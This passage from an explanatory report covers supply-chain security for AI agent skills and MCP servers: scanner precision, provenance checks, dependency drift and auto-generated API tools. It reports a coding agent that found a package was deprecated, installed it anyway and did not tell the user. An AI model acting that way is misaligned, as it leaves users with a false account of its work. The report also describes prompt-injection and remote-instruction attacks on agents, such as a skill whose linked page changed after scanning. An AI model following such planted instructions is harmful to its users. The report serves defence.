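The calculation assumes that the January rate is right and that the laboratory rates hold for listings in a real marketplace. The January rate has some independent support, because Etteib and colleagues confirmed 48 malicious skills among 30,228 on ClawHub, which is also 0.16%. Both counts are probably too low, since each team could confirm only what its detectors had found. The table shows how the result changes with other values.

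| Assumption changed | Malicious share | Detection | False alarms | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 97% | 2% | 155 | 1,997 | 7% |
| Detection as on real malicious skills | 0.16% | 87% | 2% | 139 | 1,997 | 7% |
| Low end of the range for false alarms | 0.16% | 97% | 0.7% | 155 | 699 | 18% |
| High end of that range | 0.16% | 97% | 5.7% | 155 | 5,691 | 3% |
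| A cautious threshold | 0.16% | 52% | 0.17% | 83 | 170 | 33% |
| More malicious listings | 3% | 97% | 2% | 2,910 | 1,940 | 60% |
| A mass upload | 11.9% | 97% | 2% | 11,543 | 1,762 | 87% |

Better detection would hardly make the scanner's flags more reliable, because malicious skills are rare and it already catches nearly all of them. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more. At the January rate of malicious skills, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 0.16% for half of the flags to be correct. Measuring a rate that low would require testing the scanner on thousands of harmless skills.

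The row for a cautious threshold is based on Locate-and-Judge, which its developers set to flag a skill only at high confidence. It caught 52% of the malicious skills in the laboratory. If it and the full reading flagged only the 359 reviewed skills, its false-alarm rate in the marketplaces was at most about 0.17%, even counting every disputed skill and security tool as harmless. These rates give a precision of 33%, close to the 36% that the reviewers confirmed, but the scanner would miss almost half of the attacks.

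The last row uses the malicious share that Koi found on ClawHub in early February. During an attack on that scale, most flags are correct, so an operator would have good reason to block flagged listings before reviewing them. In an ordinary month, the same policy would block about 13 harmless listings for every malicious one.

The January survey suggests that the low figures are realistic. Only 3.7% of the skills flagged in its first stage were confirmed to be malicious, and running the flagged skills in a sandbox raised precision to just 21%. The gain was limited because many harmless skills triggered both tests.

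### A first filter or the main defence

CertiK argues that review can't be the main protection for an agent with access to someone's files and accounts. Some dangerous skills will always pass, so the damage they do depends on what the agent's host lets them reach. Apple reviews the apps in its store, but it also relies on the operating system to isolate each app and enforce its permissions. OpenClaw had sandboxing when CertiK wrote, but it was optional, and CertiK expected many users to leave it off because it interrupted their work or broke skills. Those users would have to rely largely on warnings and their own judgement.

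To support the argument, CertiK put an exploitable bug in an otherwise plausible skill. ClawHub's own review rated the skill suspicious, but it installed without a meaningful warning while VirusTotal's check was pending. The researchers then used the bug to run a command on their own computer. ClawHub has since started holding releases until its automated checks finish. This closes that gap but doesn't address the broader argument, and Unit 42 found malicious skills that had passed ClawHub's checks as late as May.

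CertiK, which sells a skill scanner advertised on the same page as "The Antivirus for the AI Age", accepts that scanning can catch crude attacks and help reviewers decide what to examine. Ji and colleagues also describe static scanning as a preliminary filter that takes few resources. The disagreement is mostly about how much a skill should be allowed to do after a clean scan.

A scanner with SkillDetonate's benchmark rates would be well worth using as a filter. Reviewers would read about 2,150 listings instead of 100,000, which at ten minutes each would take about 360 hours instead of more than 16,000. A listing chosen at random has a 1 in 625 chance of being malicious. After a clean scan, the chance falls to about 1 in 20,000, or 1 in 4,700 if the scanner detects only 87% of attacks. For someone who installs 50 skills, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill would drop from about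 8% to 1% or less.

These figures hold only if attackers do not change their methods in response to the scanner. Attackers can test a skill against a public scanner before uploading it, so detection rates will probably fall after a marketplace adopts one. CertiK's case is strongest here, because a limit on what a skill can access still works when nobody has recognised the skill as malicious.

Such limits also have gaps. A sandbox would not have stopped the `money-radar` skill, for example, because the skill needed no unusual access to give biased financial advice. An organisation therefore has reason to scan skills even if it confines them all. It also has to rescan a skill whenever the publisher changes it, since a verdict applies only to the version scanned.

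## Who published a listing, and whether it changes after review

A clean scan helps a buyer only if they install the same files that were scanned. Before relying on a review, a buyer may want proof that the named publisher made the listing, that this version passed, and that everything the listing loads will also stay the same. Provenance is verifiable evidence of who made a piece of software and whether it has changed since.

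The malicious `postmark-mcp` package shows why a buyer has to check separately who published a listing and whether it has changed since review. A check of the publisher could have revealed that the package did not come from Postmark. Developers who had examined version 1.0.15 had not seen the line that version 1.0.16 added to copy their emails.

### What each method proves

| Method | Who published it | Whether it is the reviewed version | Whether everything it loads is fixed |
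|---|---|---|---|
| Verified namespace | The publisher controlled the account or domain in the name | No | No |
| Content hash | No | Yes, if the reviewer recorded the hash | Only the files it covers |
| Signature | Whoever held a particular key signed these files | Only if the signer signed the reviewed files | Only the files it covers |
| Lock file | No | No | The packages it lists, if the installer uses it |
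| Build attestation | Links the package to a source repository | Yes, if the reviewer read that version of the source | Not by itself |

A namespace check ties a listing's name to an account or domain. For a name based on example.com, the official MCP Registry can have the publisher create a pair of keys, put the public key in the domain's DNS records, and sign with the private key when logging in. Only someone who controls the domain can complete these steps. But anyone can buy a domain, and the check doesn't involve the software's files.

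A buyer can compute the hash of the files they downloaded and compare it with the one the reviewer recorded. GitHub's *agent-supply-chain*, a skill for checking other extensions, computes a hash for every file in a plugin and lists the hashes in a file named INTEGRITY.json. An attacker who could edit both the plugin and the list could compute new hashes to match, so the buyer needs a separate copy of the list, stored where the attacker cannot edit it.

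A publisher signs a listing by applying a private key to a hash of the listing's files, and buyers check the signature with the matching public key or certificate. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed those exact files, but not that anyone reviewed them first. Anyone who steals the key can also make valid signatures.

Most programs load packages by other developers, called dependencies, and those packages load others. Developers often declare a range of acceptable versions for each dependency, so the same installation command can fetch a newer release next week. A lock file records one exact version of every package, often with its hash, but it has no effect unless the installation program reads it.

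A build attestation is a signed record of which source code went into a package and how a build service assembled it. An accurate attestation could not have linked `postmark-mcp` to Postmark's own GitHub repository, but it could have linked the package to a repository the attacker owned, so a buyer would still have needed to check the repository's name.

### What the MCP Registry and skill tools check

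For most types of package, the official MCP Registry checks that an entry and its package point to each other. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* explains that an npm package must contain the server's registry name in its configuration file. Packages from PyPI, NuGet and container registries carry the name in a README or a label. Someone cannot list another developer's package as their own because they cannot add their server's name to it. They can still copy the code and publish it as their own package, as the Postmark attacker did. According to StackOne, a company that builds integrations for agents, a remote server has no package to label, so its address must be on the domain that the publisher verified.

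The registry has different rules for MCPB bundles, single files that package a local server. The entry must include the bundle's SHA-256 hash. The registry does not validate the hash, but client programs do before installing the bundle. If a bundle contains all its dependencies, the hash also covers them. The documentation describes no ownership check for bundles, only requirements that the file come from a GitHub or GitLab release and that its URL contain "mcp".

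Publishers cannot change an entry's version or other metadata in the Model Context Protocol registry after publication. One exception is the status field, which can change to "deprecated" or "deleted". The registry also rejects version strings that look like ranges. These rules give buyers a stable record of what a publisher submitted, but the software is stored elsewhere, so a remote server's publisher can change its code without changing the entry.

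The Model Context Protocol registry now grants a GitHub organisation's namespace only to people with the Owner role in that organisation. Ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member could have published or overwritten servers under the organisation's name.

Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a plain folder of files. Other organisations have since built tools to track and sign these folders.

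GitHub (2026) released a preview of one such tool, `gh skill`, in April. When a user installs a skill, the tool records a hash of the skill's whole folder and later compares it with the publisher's current version to find changes. Users can pin a skill to one version, and the tool skips pinned skills during updates. Pinning would have kept early users of the cloned Paperclip skills on the harmless version. Publishers can also make a release immutable, so even an attacker who takes over the repository cannot replace it.

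The tool writes the skill's repository, version and hash into the header of SKILL.md, so these details stay with the skill when someone copies it. This helps with tracking, but anyone can edit the header, so it doesn't prove where the skill came from. GitHub warns that it does not verify the skills and that they may contain hidden instructions or malicious scripts.

NVIDIA signs its own agent skills. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes a signature that covers every file in a skill's folder except the signature itself. Strict verification fails if someone changes or adds a file, although users can choose to ignore additions. NVIDIA scans a skill before signing it, but the security scan leaves out the folders for artifacts and evaluations, according to *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills*. The signature covers those folders too, so a valid signature doesn't mean that the scanner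 examined every signed file.

A draft standard from Cloudflare would let a website publish an index of its skills with a hash for each, so that an agent could check a skill after downloading it. *Agent Skills discovery*, from specification.website, gives the steps. The check would detect a file altered on another server, but not one altered by an attacker who controlled the website, since they could update the index too.

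Little evidence shows how many people use any of these protections. Neither GitHub's announcement nor NVIDIA's guides include adoption figures. In a small sample of 101 server configurations, the security vendor MCProtect found that 63 named no package version, so each launch could run whatever release was newest. Almost all of the other 38 avoided the problem by using remote hosting, Docker containers or uvx, a program that starts Python packages. That result may be too favourable, because a remote server can change at any time, and a server started with uvx can change even when its configuration names an exact version.

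### A pinned server with changing dependencies

Corelight, a network security company, found such a server on an administrator's workstation in its own lab. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although nobody had changed its configuration and its own version number stayed the same. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, a library that handles login tokens, and the MCP software development kit.

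The workstation's coding assistants started their servers with uvx, and each configuration specified an exact release or commit (a recorded state of the source code). For one community server, uvx used the package's declared dependencies and ignored the lock file in the project's repository, so it chose versions for about 60 packages again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. An assistant started one server 162 times in a week, mostly from a saved copy, but the saved copies included 19 builds of the same release, or roughly one new build every two days.

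Attackers sometimes hijack a popular package and publish a malicious release, which may be available for only minutes or hours. Frequent rebuilding raises the chance of installing it in that time. Suppose a workstation rebuilds a server every two days and a malicious release of one dependency stays up for six hours. If the declared version range allows the new release, the workstation has about a one in eight chance of installing it. Among 20 workstations that rebuild independently, the chance that at least one installs it is about 93%.

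In one week, the MCP servers on Corelight's workstation made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall and the system that collects security alerts. A hijacked package there could have exploited this access. In June 2026, a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm infected MCP-themed packages on PyPI and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants.

In *Every 10th MCP server is one person*, the software company Archestra gives users the common advice to name an exact version because "a pinned version cannot be silently swapped underneath." Corelight's observation qualifies this advice, since the claim is true of the package the user names but not of the packages it loads.

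Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry, either on every launch or each time someone installed the server or built a container image. The risk is much lower for a server that fetches packages only at installation, because the server stays the same on that machine until someone reinstalls it. Zorz does not report how many of the 23 fetched packages on every launch. The 35 servers were not a random sample, so the two-thirds proportion may not hold for MCP servers in general.

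James Lagermann, who found the problem at Corelight, notified the maintainers of the 23 servers or the services that share them. One company that hosts an agent marketplace has since added the issue to its security review, and one vendor is repackaging its server.

To stop the changes, Corelight froze five servers by pinning each to a commit and installing it once from a lock file with hashes. The assistants then launched the installed copies directly, with update checks off. Over the next two weeks they started the servers 457 times, and the list of installed packages always matched the one from the first day. At the earlier rate, a single server would have gone through about six sets of dependencies in that time, so the test was long enough to show that freezing worked. The test compared package lists and did not look for malicious code, so a bad package in the original lock file would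 have gone unnoticed through all 457 starts.

Freezing also delays security fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have installed that day, and some were security-sensitive. Lagermann recommends following the maintainers' advice on updates. He has the servers he maintains checked for vulnerabilities every night and updates them the next morning if the check finds one. An organisation without that capacity could update on a schedule and skip releases less than a few days old, unless they fix a known flaw. Someone may catch a hijacked release in those first few days.

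A marketplace can do some of this work for its users. Docker pins the servers in its MCP Catalog to particular commits. Moving a server to a newer commit requires a separate proposal, which two AI coding agents check for risky or malicious changes before a person makes the final decision. The reviewers can read just the changes instead of the whole server. Pinning the commit does not necessarily pin the dependencies, so the server still needs a lock file that its installer uses.

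### Instructions fetched after review

Even a complete lock file covers only software packages. In June 2026 the security firm AIR demonstrated that an agent can load unreviewed instructions through a skill whose files never change. As The Hacker News (2026) reports, the skill referred agents to a setup page on a website AIR controlled. The page was harmless when scanners checked the skill, and every scanner AIR tried marked it safe. After people installed the skill, AIR changed the page, and agents followed the new instructions. AIR limited the demonstration to collecting users' email addresses.

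A hash, signature or pinned version would have remained valid throughout, because these cover the skill's files and AIR changed only the website. The skill also gained an undeserved reputation when a collection with about 36,000 GitHub stars accepted it and the skill then appeared under that collection's star count.

AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. No one has independently confirmed either claim, and AIR used the same report to promote a managed skill marketplace it was launching. There is better evidence for the method. Trail of Bits, another security firm, had bypassed several of the same scanners three weeks earlier. According to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, criminals had also spent months submitting clean skills that fetched their harmful part from an outside site.

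A marketplace could require publishers to include all instructions in the package, where a reviewer can read them and a hash can reveal later changes. Anthropic's directory already forbids developers from directing Claude to behavioural instructions from an external source. Requiring all instructions to be in the package would rule out some useful skills, such as those that consult frequently updated documentation. The rule would also be hard to enforce completely, because an agent may follow a link that looks like ordinary reference material.

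Remote MCP servers pose a similar problem with all their code, because it runs on the publisher's machine. *MCP Server Supply Chain Risk* (2026), on the personal blog tianpan.co, gives the example of a weather tool whose publisher rewrites its description after the user has approved it, so that it also asks for a private SSH key. The host could catch this by hashing the tool's definition at approval and asking the user to approve it again if it changes. But the host can't hash the server's code, so the publisher could still leave the description alone and change only what the server does with the data it receives.

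### Misleading names and dead addresses

A publisher's name can mislead buyers if a marketplace does not enforce its own rules. According to OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims*, ClawHub requires any plugin whose name begins with `@example-org/` to come from the owner of that name. In June 2026, researchers at Manifold Security found 23 plugins under `@openclaw/` and `@clawhub/` that belonged to unrelated accounts. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 557 of the marketplace's 1,508 plugins had an owner prefix of this kind, and that ClawHub enforced the ownership rule inconsistently. According to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*, ClawHub had not reserved its official names for every package already published.

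All 23 plugins could execute code. One was named `@openclaw/security-gate`, which a user could easily have mistaken for an official safety tool. Manifold reviewed every plugin by hand and found no evidence of malicious code, so this was a failure to verify names rather than a confirmed attack.

Manifold reported the problem on 17 June, and ClawHub had unlisted the plugins by 19 June, according to VPN Central's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools*. ClawHub also set up a process for disputed names. A claimant can submit public evidence, such as control of a domain or of the same name on npm, and staff can transfer the name or hide the listing. The process depends on the rightful owner noticing the problem, and a small project may not be watching ClawHub.

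Even a correctly verified name can pass to someone else. OX Security examined 5,095 hostnames, the internet addresses of MCP servers, from three public registries. Infosecurity Magazine reports that more than 2% of them, or over 100, no longer resolved to any machine. Some of the domains were unregistered and available to buy. A buyer could set up a server at the old address and receive requests from any agent still configured to use it.

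Under the official MCP Registry's rules, the buyer could probably also publish new versions under the old name. The registry accepts a key in a domain's DNS records as proof of control, and the buyer could add one. Verification shows who controls the domain now, which may not be the person who controlled it when a reviewer approved the server. OX's figure counts dead addresses, and the magazine does not report that anyone has exploited one.

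### Abandoned servers and the limit of provenance

Coding agents may also install or suggest deprecated MCP servers, which their maintainers no longer support. Researchers at Glow Labs reviewed sessions in which this happened. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports that in 98% of these sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the name from its model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package. One developer asked for a GitHub server and got an archived example from Anthropic, although GitHub maintains its own.

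Glow studied only sessions in which a deprecated server had already come up, so the 98% is not the rate at which agents install abandoned software. It does suggest that the agents rarely checked whether a package was current. Checking did not always help, and in one session the agent looked up the package, learned that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. Glow saw the same pattern in several products and in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

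The deprecated packages that Glow counted have had more than 17.3 million npm downloads since July 2025, though automated traffic probably accounts for many of these. The researchers found four serious vulnerabilities in the servers. The worst was in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent run any command on the user's machine through this server, and the user's earlier approval of web browsing would let the command through. Glow had seen no attacks that used the flaw. The maintainers said they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix the flaw.

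Removing the packages can be difficult. According to Glow's Nadav Claude Cohen, npm does not let owners withdraw a package that has several owners, that other public packages depend on, or that people downloaded 300 or more times in the previous week. The old GitHub server had six owners and 185,239 downloads in a week. Agent makers could block the installation of deprecated servers, but this would protect only their own users. In the meantime, organisations can check whether a package is deprecated before approving it and search their existing configurations for the old names.

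NVIDIA tells its own users that a signature "does not prove a skill is safe." The abandoned browser server has a flaw that lets an attacker run commands, yet it could pass every provenance check in the table. It came from its real maintainers, its files could match the published release exactly, and a lock file could pin all its dependencies. By contrast, the 23 plugins on ClawHub had misleading names, but their code appeared to be harmless.

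Provenance can still prevent some attacks. A user who compared the publisher of the cloned Paperclip skills with Paperclip's real GitHub account could have rejected the copy before it turned malicious. After an attack, a verified publisher name helps a marketplace find the same account's other listings, and hashes help customers identify the exact versions to delete. But attackers can adapt to these checks fairly easily by opening a new account, proving they control it, and signing malware with their own valid key.

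## What automatic generation exposes compared with hand-built tools

An organisation that generates tools from its own API's specification knows who wrote the API. Its main risk is that an agent can do much more with the API than anyone intended, because many generators turn every operation in the specification into a tool. Developers who build an MCP server by hand choose which operations to include. Mastouri and colleagues measured what those developers left out, and wrote a generator, AutoMCP, to test tools made directly from a specification.

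### Generating tools for an invoice API

Consider an imaginary invoice API with four operations and one API key. Without its parameters and responses, the specification looks like this:

```yaml
openapi: 3.0.3
servers:
  - url: https://api.invoices.example/v1
components:
  securitySchemes:
    ApiKey: {type: apiKey, in: header, name: X-API-Key}
security:
  - ApiKey: []
paths:
  /invoices:
    get: {operationId: list_invoices, summary: List invoices}
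  /invoices/{id}:
    get: {operationId: get_invoice, summary: Read one invoice}
  /invoices/{id}/refund:
    post: {operationId: refund_invoice, summary: Refund an invoice}
  /customers/{id}:
    delete: {operationId: delete_customer, summary: Delete a customer}
```

The basic version of AutoMCP would turn this file into an MCP server in five steps:

1. It loads the file and works out which version of OpenAPI the file uses. It takes the first address under `servers` as the base URL for every request.
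2. It resolves references. Many specifications define an object such as an invoice once and point to that definition wherever they need it. AutoMCP copies each definition into place, fixes common errors such as duplicate operation IDs, and lists all the operations.
3. It reads the authentication section. Here it finds one API key, which goes in a header named `X-API-Key`, and creates a placeholder for the key in a settings file named `.env`. If the API used OAuth 2.0, a standard for granting access through a login page, AutoMCP would also generate a small login program to obtain tokens.
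4. It makes one tool for each operation. The specification supplies the tool's name, description and parameters. AutoMCP also writes a handler, the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, and the handler attaches the credential to each request.
5. It saves the server program and the `.env` file. Someone then enters the API key in `.env`, which is the only manual step.

Nothing in step 4 depends on how much harm an operation could do. A simplified handler for the delete operation might look like this:

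```python
@mcp.tool(name="delete_customer", description="Delete a customer")
def delete_customer(id: str):
    return requests.delete(
        f"{BASE_URL}/customers/{id}",
        headers={"X-API-Key": os.environ["API_KEY"]},
    ).json()
```

The handler for reading an invoice would have a different name, description, path and HTTP method, but it would use the same key. If a user asks the agent to tidy up duplicate records, the model might call `delete_customer` with the wrong ID. The server would add the key and send the request. Because the API would receive only a valid request with a valid key, it would delete the customer if the key allowed it.

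Some generators also use the HTTP method to label a tool's effects. Microsoft's *Configure App Service built-in MCP (preview)* describes a service that marks GET operations as read-only, DELETE operations as destructive, and POST operations as not destructive. With those labels, a host that requires confirmation only for destructive actions would require it for `delete_customer` but not for `refund_invoice`, even though a mistaken refund sends money out of the business.

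### What developers leave out

To find out what developers include, Mastouri and colleagues compared official servers with the vendors' whole APIs. They drew a sample of 116 official servers from Anthropic's catalogue of 31 July 2025, keeping only projects with at least ten GitHub stars. They could make the comparison for 42 of these, because the vendor also published an OpenAPI specification.

The 42 specifications contained 6,966 operations. Three researchers matched the tools of ten servers to these operations by hand, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then matched the rest. On the hand-matched tools, the model's precision was 90% and its recall was 84%, so it missed some of the operations the tools used.

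Developers exposed 1,013 operations through 968 tools. The median server exposed 19% of its API's operations, and only five servers exposed every operation. The table combines the operations of all 42 APIs. The last five rows group operations by purpose, so they overlap with the first three.

| Kind of operation | In the specifications | Exposed by developers | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read (GET) | 3,418 | about 663 | 81% |
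| Create or change (POST, PUT, PATCH) | 2,679 | about 293 | 89% |
| Delete (DELETE) | 867 | about 57 | 93% |
| Authentication | 201 | about 11 | 95% |
| Authorisation | 209 | about 12 | 94% |
| User management | 242 | about 10 | 96% |
| Settings and configuration | 117 | about 3 | 97% |
| Analytics | 186 | about 135 | 27% |

A generator that makes one tool per operation would expose all 867 delete operations, about 15 times as many as the developers did. It would also expose all 209 authorisation operations, which control things like roles and permissions, while the developers exposed about 12.

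The count of 57 is approximate because of the matching errors. If GPT-4.1 made mistakes on deletes at the same rate as on the hand-matched tools, the true number would be about 61, which hardly changes the comparison. The 93% figure gives more weight to large APIs, and when each API counts equally, developers left out about 80% of deletes.

The number of DELETE operations is only a rough measure of danger. Deleting a notification setting does little harm, while a POST operation can refund an invoice or cancel an account. Developers exposed about 293 operations that create or change something, so hand-built servers also give agents many ways to do damage.

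A hand-built tool's name may not reveal everything it can do either. About one tool in ten combined several operations. For example, one tool on GitHub's server can read, change or delete a repository's notification subscription. Someone who looked only for tools with "delete" in their names would miss it.

Apart from leaving operations out, most developers added little protection. Of the 87 servers that relied entirely on a REST API, 80 passed requests to the API and returned the responses. Only three added controls such as caching, rate limits or checks on responses. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) found that most destructive MCP tools had either no confirmation step on the server or only a flag that the model could set itself. A hand-built delete tool may therefore be as dangerous as a generated one, but a hand-built server is much less likely to include a delete tool.

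### Caution or a limit on tool count

Developers have a practical reason to offer fewer tools. Each description takes up space in the model's context, and models get worse at choosing the right tool as the list grows. Mastouri and colleagues cite tests in which performance fell by 7% to 85% as the number of tools increased. Their own data fit this explanation, since the median server exposed 68% of the operations in APIs with up to 25 operations but 6% in those with more than 300.

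If a limit on numbers were the only reason, developers would probably leave out each kind of operation at about the same rate. To test this, the researchers calculated a figure called lift for each kind of operation in each API:

lift = share of that kind exposed / share of all the API's operations exposed

For example, if a server exposes 20% of an API's operations but only 10% of its deletes, the lift for deletes is 0.5. A lift of 1 means developers neither favoured nor avoided that kind of operation. Across the APIs, the average lift was 1.26 for reading, 0.63 for deleting, 0.34 for authorisation, 0.27 for authentication and 0.15 for settings. Mastouri and colleagues conclude that developers deliberately chose which operations to expose.

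The pooled figures allow a rough estimate of how much that choice matters. Developers exposed 14.5% of all operations, so if they had picked at random, they would have exposed about 126 of the 867 deletes. They exposed only 57. By this estimate, 741 of the 810 missing deletes are absent because the servers offer few operations overall, and the other 69 because developers preferred other operations.

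Even those 69 may not reflect concern about safety. Developers may have chosen the operations that users were most likely to want, such as searches and reports. An agent that already has a key has little use for operations that log someone in. Developers also tended to avoid deprecated operations (an average lift of 0.66) and those with unusually long paths (0.80), which suggests that usefulness and simplicity affected their choices. The researchers found that developers omitted operations selectively, but they examined only code and specifications and did not ask developers for their reasons, so they could not establish whether caution was one of them.

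New methods are removing the limit on tool count. Cloudflare offers an MCP server that gives agents access to its entire API, which has more than 2,500 endpoints. One tool searches the API's specification, and another runs JavaScript that the model writes to call the operations it finds. According to Cloudflare's *Code Mode*, the tools take up about 1,000 tokens of context however large the API is.

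The model's code runs in a sandbox, which isolates the code but does not undo the effects of its requests. If the customer's credential permits deletion, the code can still delete things. Cloudflare is one example, but other vendors that left out delete operations only to save space could also start exposing them.

### How well generated tools work

Mastouri and colleagues tested AutoMCP on a larger set of specifications, combining the 42 from the comparison with a random sample of 50 from public collections. Removing duplicates left 80. They report results for only 77, which contain 8,890 operations, and do not explain why the other three are missing.

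The researchers selected 2,190 generated tools, told Claude which one to call each time, and gave it valid inputs. They counted a call as successful only if the API accepted it and it had the intended effect, which for a delete meant that the record was gone. The test did not measure whether an agent would choose the right tool on its own.

Of the 2,190 tools, 1,666 (76%) worked. For 59 of the 77 APIs, every sampled tool worked. Failures usually affected most or all of an API's tools, because they came from a mistake in a part of the specification that applied to the whole API.

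| Defect in the specification | APIs affected | Sampled tools affected |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong authentication declaration | 8 | 416 |
| Malformed or incomplete base URL | 7 | 149 |
| Required header or token prefix not declared | 5 | 121 |
| Operation wrongly marked as needing no authentication | 2 | 24 |
| Wrong parameter type | 1 | 4 |

Some APIs had more than one defect, so the rows overlap. The specification for Apaleo, a hotel software company, omitted the address from which a program obtains its access token, so a generator that reads only the specification cannot obtain that address. Notion's specification did not declare a version header and marked operations that required a login as public.

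Missing or wrong authentication declarations were the most common problem, partly because of two large APIs. None of the 151 Stripe tools or 81 GitHub tools in the sample worked, and these tools accounted for 44% of all failures. Without those two APIs, AutoMCP's success rate would have been 85%.

The researchers then added a repair program called SpecFix. It opens the vendor's documentation in an automated browser and uses fixed rules to find contradictions between the documentation and the specification. GPT-4.1 checks each suspected defect and writes the smallest change that would fix each one it confirms.

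SpecFix looks for the first three defects in the table. It found 19 of 20 known cases, with one false alarm, and repaired 16 correctly. The share of working tools rose to 94.2% (2,063 of 2,190), and all the sampled Stripe and GitHub tools now worked. The repairs also broke 10 tools that had worked before.

Two of the three incorrect repairs concerned the API's address. The documentation did not give the real one, so GPT-4.1 filled in `https://api.example.com` instead of leaving the defect unrepaired. That address is an obvious placeholder, but a generated handler normally sends its credential to whatever address the specification contains. A person should check any address a model supplies before entering a key.

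The 94.2% figure measures whether the tools work, not whether they are safe. When the specification declares authentication incorrectly, the API rejects the agent's requests, including any mistaken deletes. Repairing the specification makes the dangerous tools work along with the useful ones, so a successful repair gives an organisation more reason to decide which tools to expose.

### What AutoMCP's filter removes

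The full version of AutoMCP also filters out some kinds of operation. Mastouri and colleagues ranked the kinds by how often developers left them out, then excluded six of the most frequently omitted: authentication, authorisation, settings, user management, deprecated operations and deletes.

AutoMCP takes some of an operation's labels from the specification, such as whether it uses the DELETE method. GPT-4.1 adds others based on the operation's purpose, using "Other" when no known category fits. AutoMCP drops an operation only if all its labels are on the exclusion list. This rule keeps operations that also serve a purpose developers commonly include, but it also keeps some DELETE operations.

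In the invoice API, `delete_customer` would have the label for deletes and at least one label for its purpose. If GPT-4.1 labelled it as user management, AutoMCP would drop it, because both labels are on the list. If GPT-4.1 labelled it as "Other" or as inventory management, which includes billing and invoices, AutoMCP would keep it. Whether an agent can delete customers could therefore depend on how a language model classifies one word in the specification.

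It is unclear which labels count. The study also labels operations that need authentication or have a request body, and neither label is on the exclusion list. If AutoMCP counted these labels, it would keep any delete operation that declared a need for authentication. It probably does not apply the rule that literally, because it removed 1,636 of the 8,890 operations. The researchers do not report how many delete operations were left.

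The refund tool would stay regardless of which purpose labels GPT-4.1 chose, unless the specification marked the operation as deprecated and every other label was also on the list. Operations for managing encryption keys and API keys would usually stay too, because key management is not on AutoMCP's list, even though developers left out about 87% of these operations. A rule that dropped an operation if any of its labels were on the list would remove every DELETE operation, but it might not remove operations that issue refunds or create new keys.

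Mastouri and colleagues designed the filter mainly to reduce the number of tools. After filtering, AutoMCP also combines each operation that lists a collection with the one that reads a single item from it. In the invoice API, `list_invoices` and `get_invoice` would become one tool with an optional ID. In tests on 232 endpoints that followed this pattern, the combined tools always reproduced the original behaviour.

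Together, the two steps reduced the total from 8,890 tools to 6,768 and the median per API from 73 to 49. That is still far more than most developers offer. In this test, AutoMCP reduced the GitHub specification's 1,114 operations to 789 tools, while GitHub's own server has 51.

### How common generation is, and what is on by default

Mastouri and colleagues found that only about 4.5% of the official servers in a July 2025 catalogue used OpenAPI-based generation. There appears to be no more recent count. The share could be higher today because several large cloud providers now offer generation as a setting. The catalogue also excludes servers that companies build for internal use, where a quick way to connect an existing API may be especially attractive.

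Many of these products include every operation by default. FastMCP, a popular framework for building MCP servers, turns every endpoint into a tool. Developers can exclude endpoints by method, path or tag, or add a final rule that excludes everything they have not explicitly allowed. FastMCP's guide recommends generation for prototypes but advises against copying a whole API this way, because models perform much better with carefully chosen tools. An open-source alternative, *mcp-openapi-proxy*, also makes a tool from every valid endpoint in its default mode.

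The same default appears in hosted products. Microsoft's App Service exposes every operation unless the owner lists particular ones or switches some off. Microsoft warns that any connected client can call every published operation. Apigee, Google Cloud's API management product, turns the operations documented in the specification into tools. Administrators can limit which tools each client sees and calls, as Google Cloud's *Manage MCP tool access with API products* explains, but they have to set this up.

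Some other products require the administrator to choose which operations to expose. In Microsoft's Azure API Management, the administrator can select individual operations or all of them. Aklivity's *OpenAPI Specs as Tools* describes a gateway, Zilla, whose configuration selects operations by name, tag or wildcard. Zilla also exposes most individually selected GET operations as resources, which an agent can read, and reserves tools mainly for operations that perform actions.

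AWS has different rules for two ways of connecting an API to the same gateway. If a customer uploads an OpenAPI file, each operation needs an `operationId` to become a tool, according to AWS's *OpenAPI schema targets*. A missing ID could keep a dangerous operation out, but only by accident. If the API already runs on Amazon API Gateway, the customer must supply an allow list of paths and HTTP methods, according to *Amazon API Gateway REST API stages as targets*. A customer who enters `/*` and every method would still expose nearly everything, so the list limits exposure only if the customer chooses its entries carefully.

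The credential is chosen separately from the list of tools. In FastMCP, a developer sets the authentication once, on the HTTP client that sends all the requests. AWS ignores the specification's authentication declarations and has customers configure credentials on the gateway. This avoids the most common defect that Mastouri and colleagues found, but one powerful credential may then serve both the read and delete tools.

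The companies' documentation lists these defaults but not how many customers keep them. The defaults matter most when an API changes. By default, Microsoft's App Service detects a new version of the specification, exposes any new operations automatically and notifies connected clients. If the invoice team added an operation to cancel all unpaid invoices, agents could receive a tool for it before anyone had decided they should have it. With an explicit list of allowed operations, the new one would stay unavailable until someone added it to the list.

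Regenerating a server can also undo manual changes. *DeltaMCP* (2026) describes a system that updates only the parts of a server affected by a new specification, because full regeneration would overwrite custom code. The researchers used AutoMCP to build a server from a 2015 specification for Azure's storage API, then updated it to the latest version with DeltaMCP. If someone removed `delete_customer` from a generated server's code but left it in the specification, the next full regeneration would restore it. To keep it out, they would have to exclude it in the generator's settings or remove it from the specification.

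## Security flaws in tool generators and in the specifications they read

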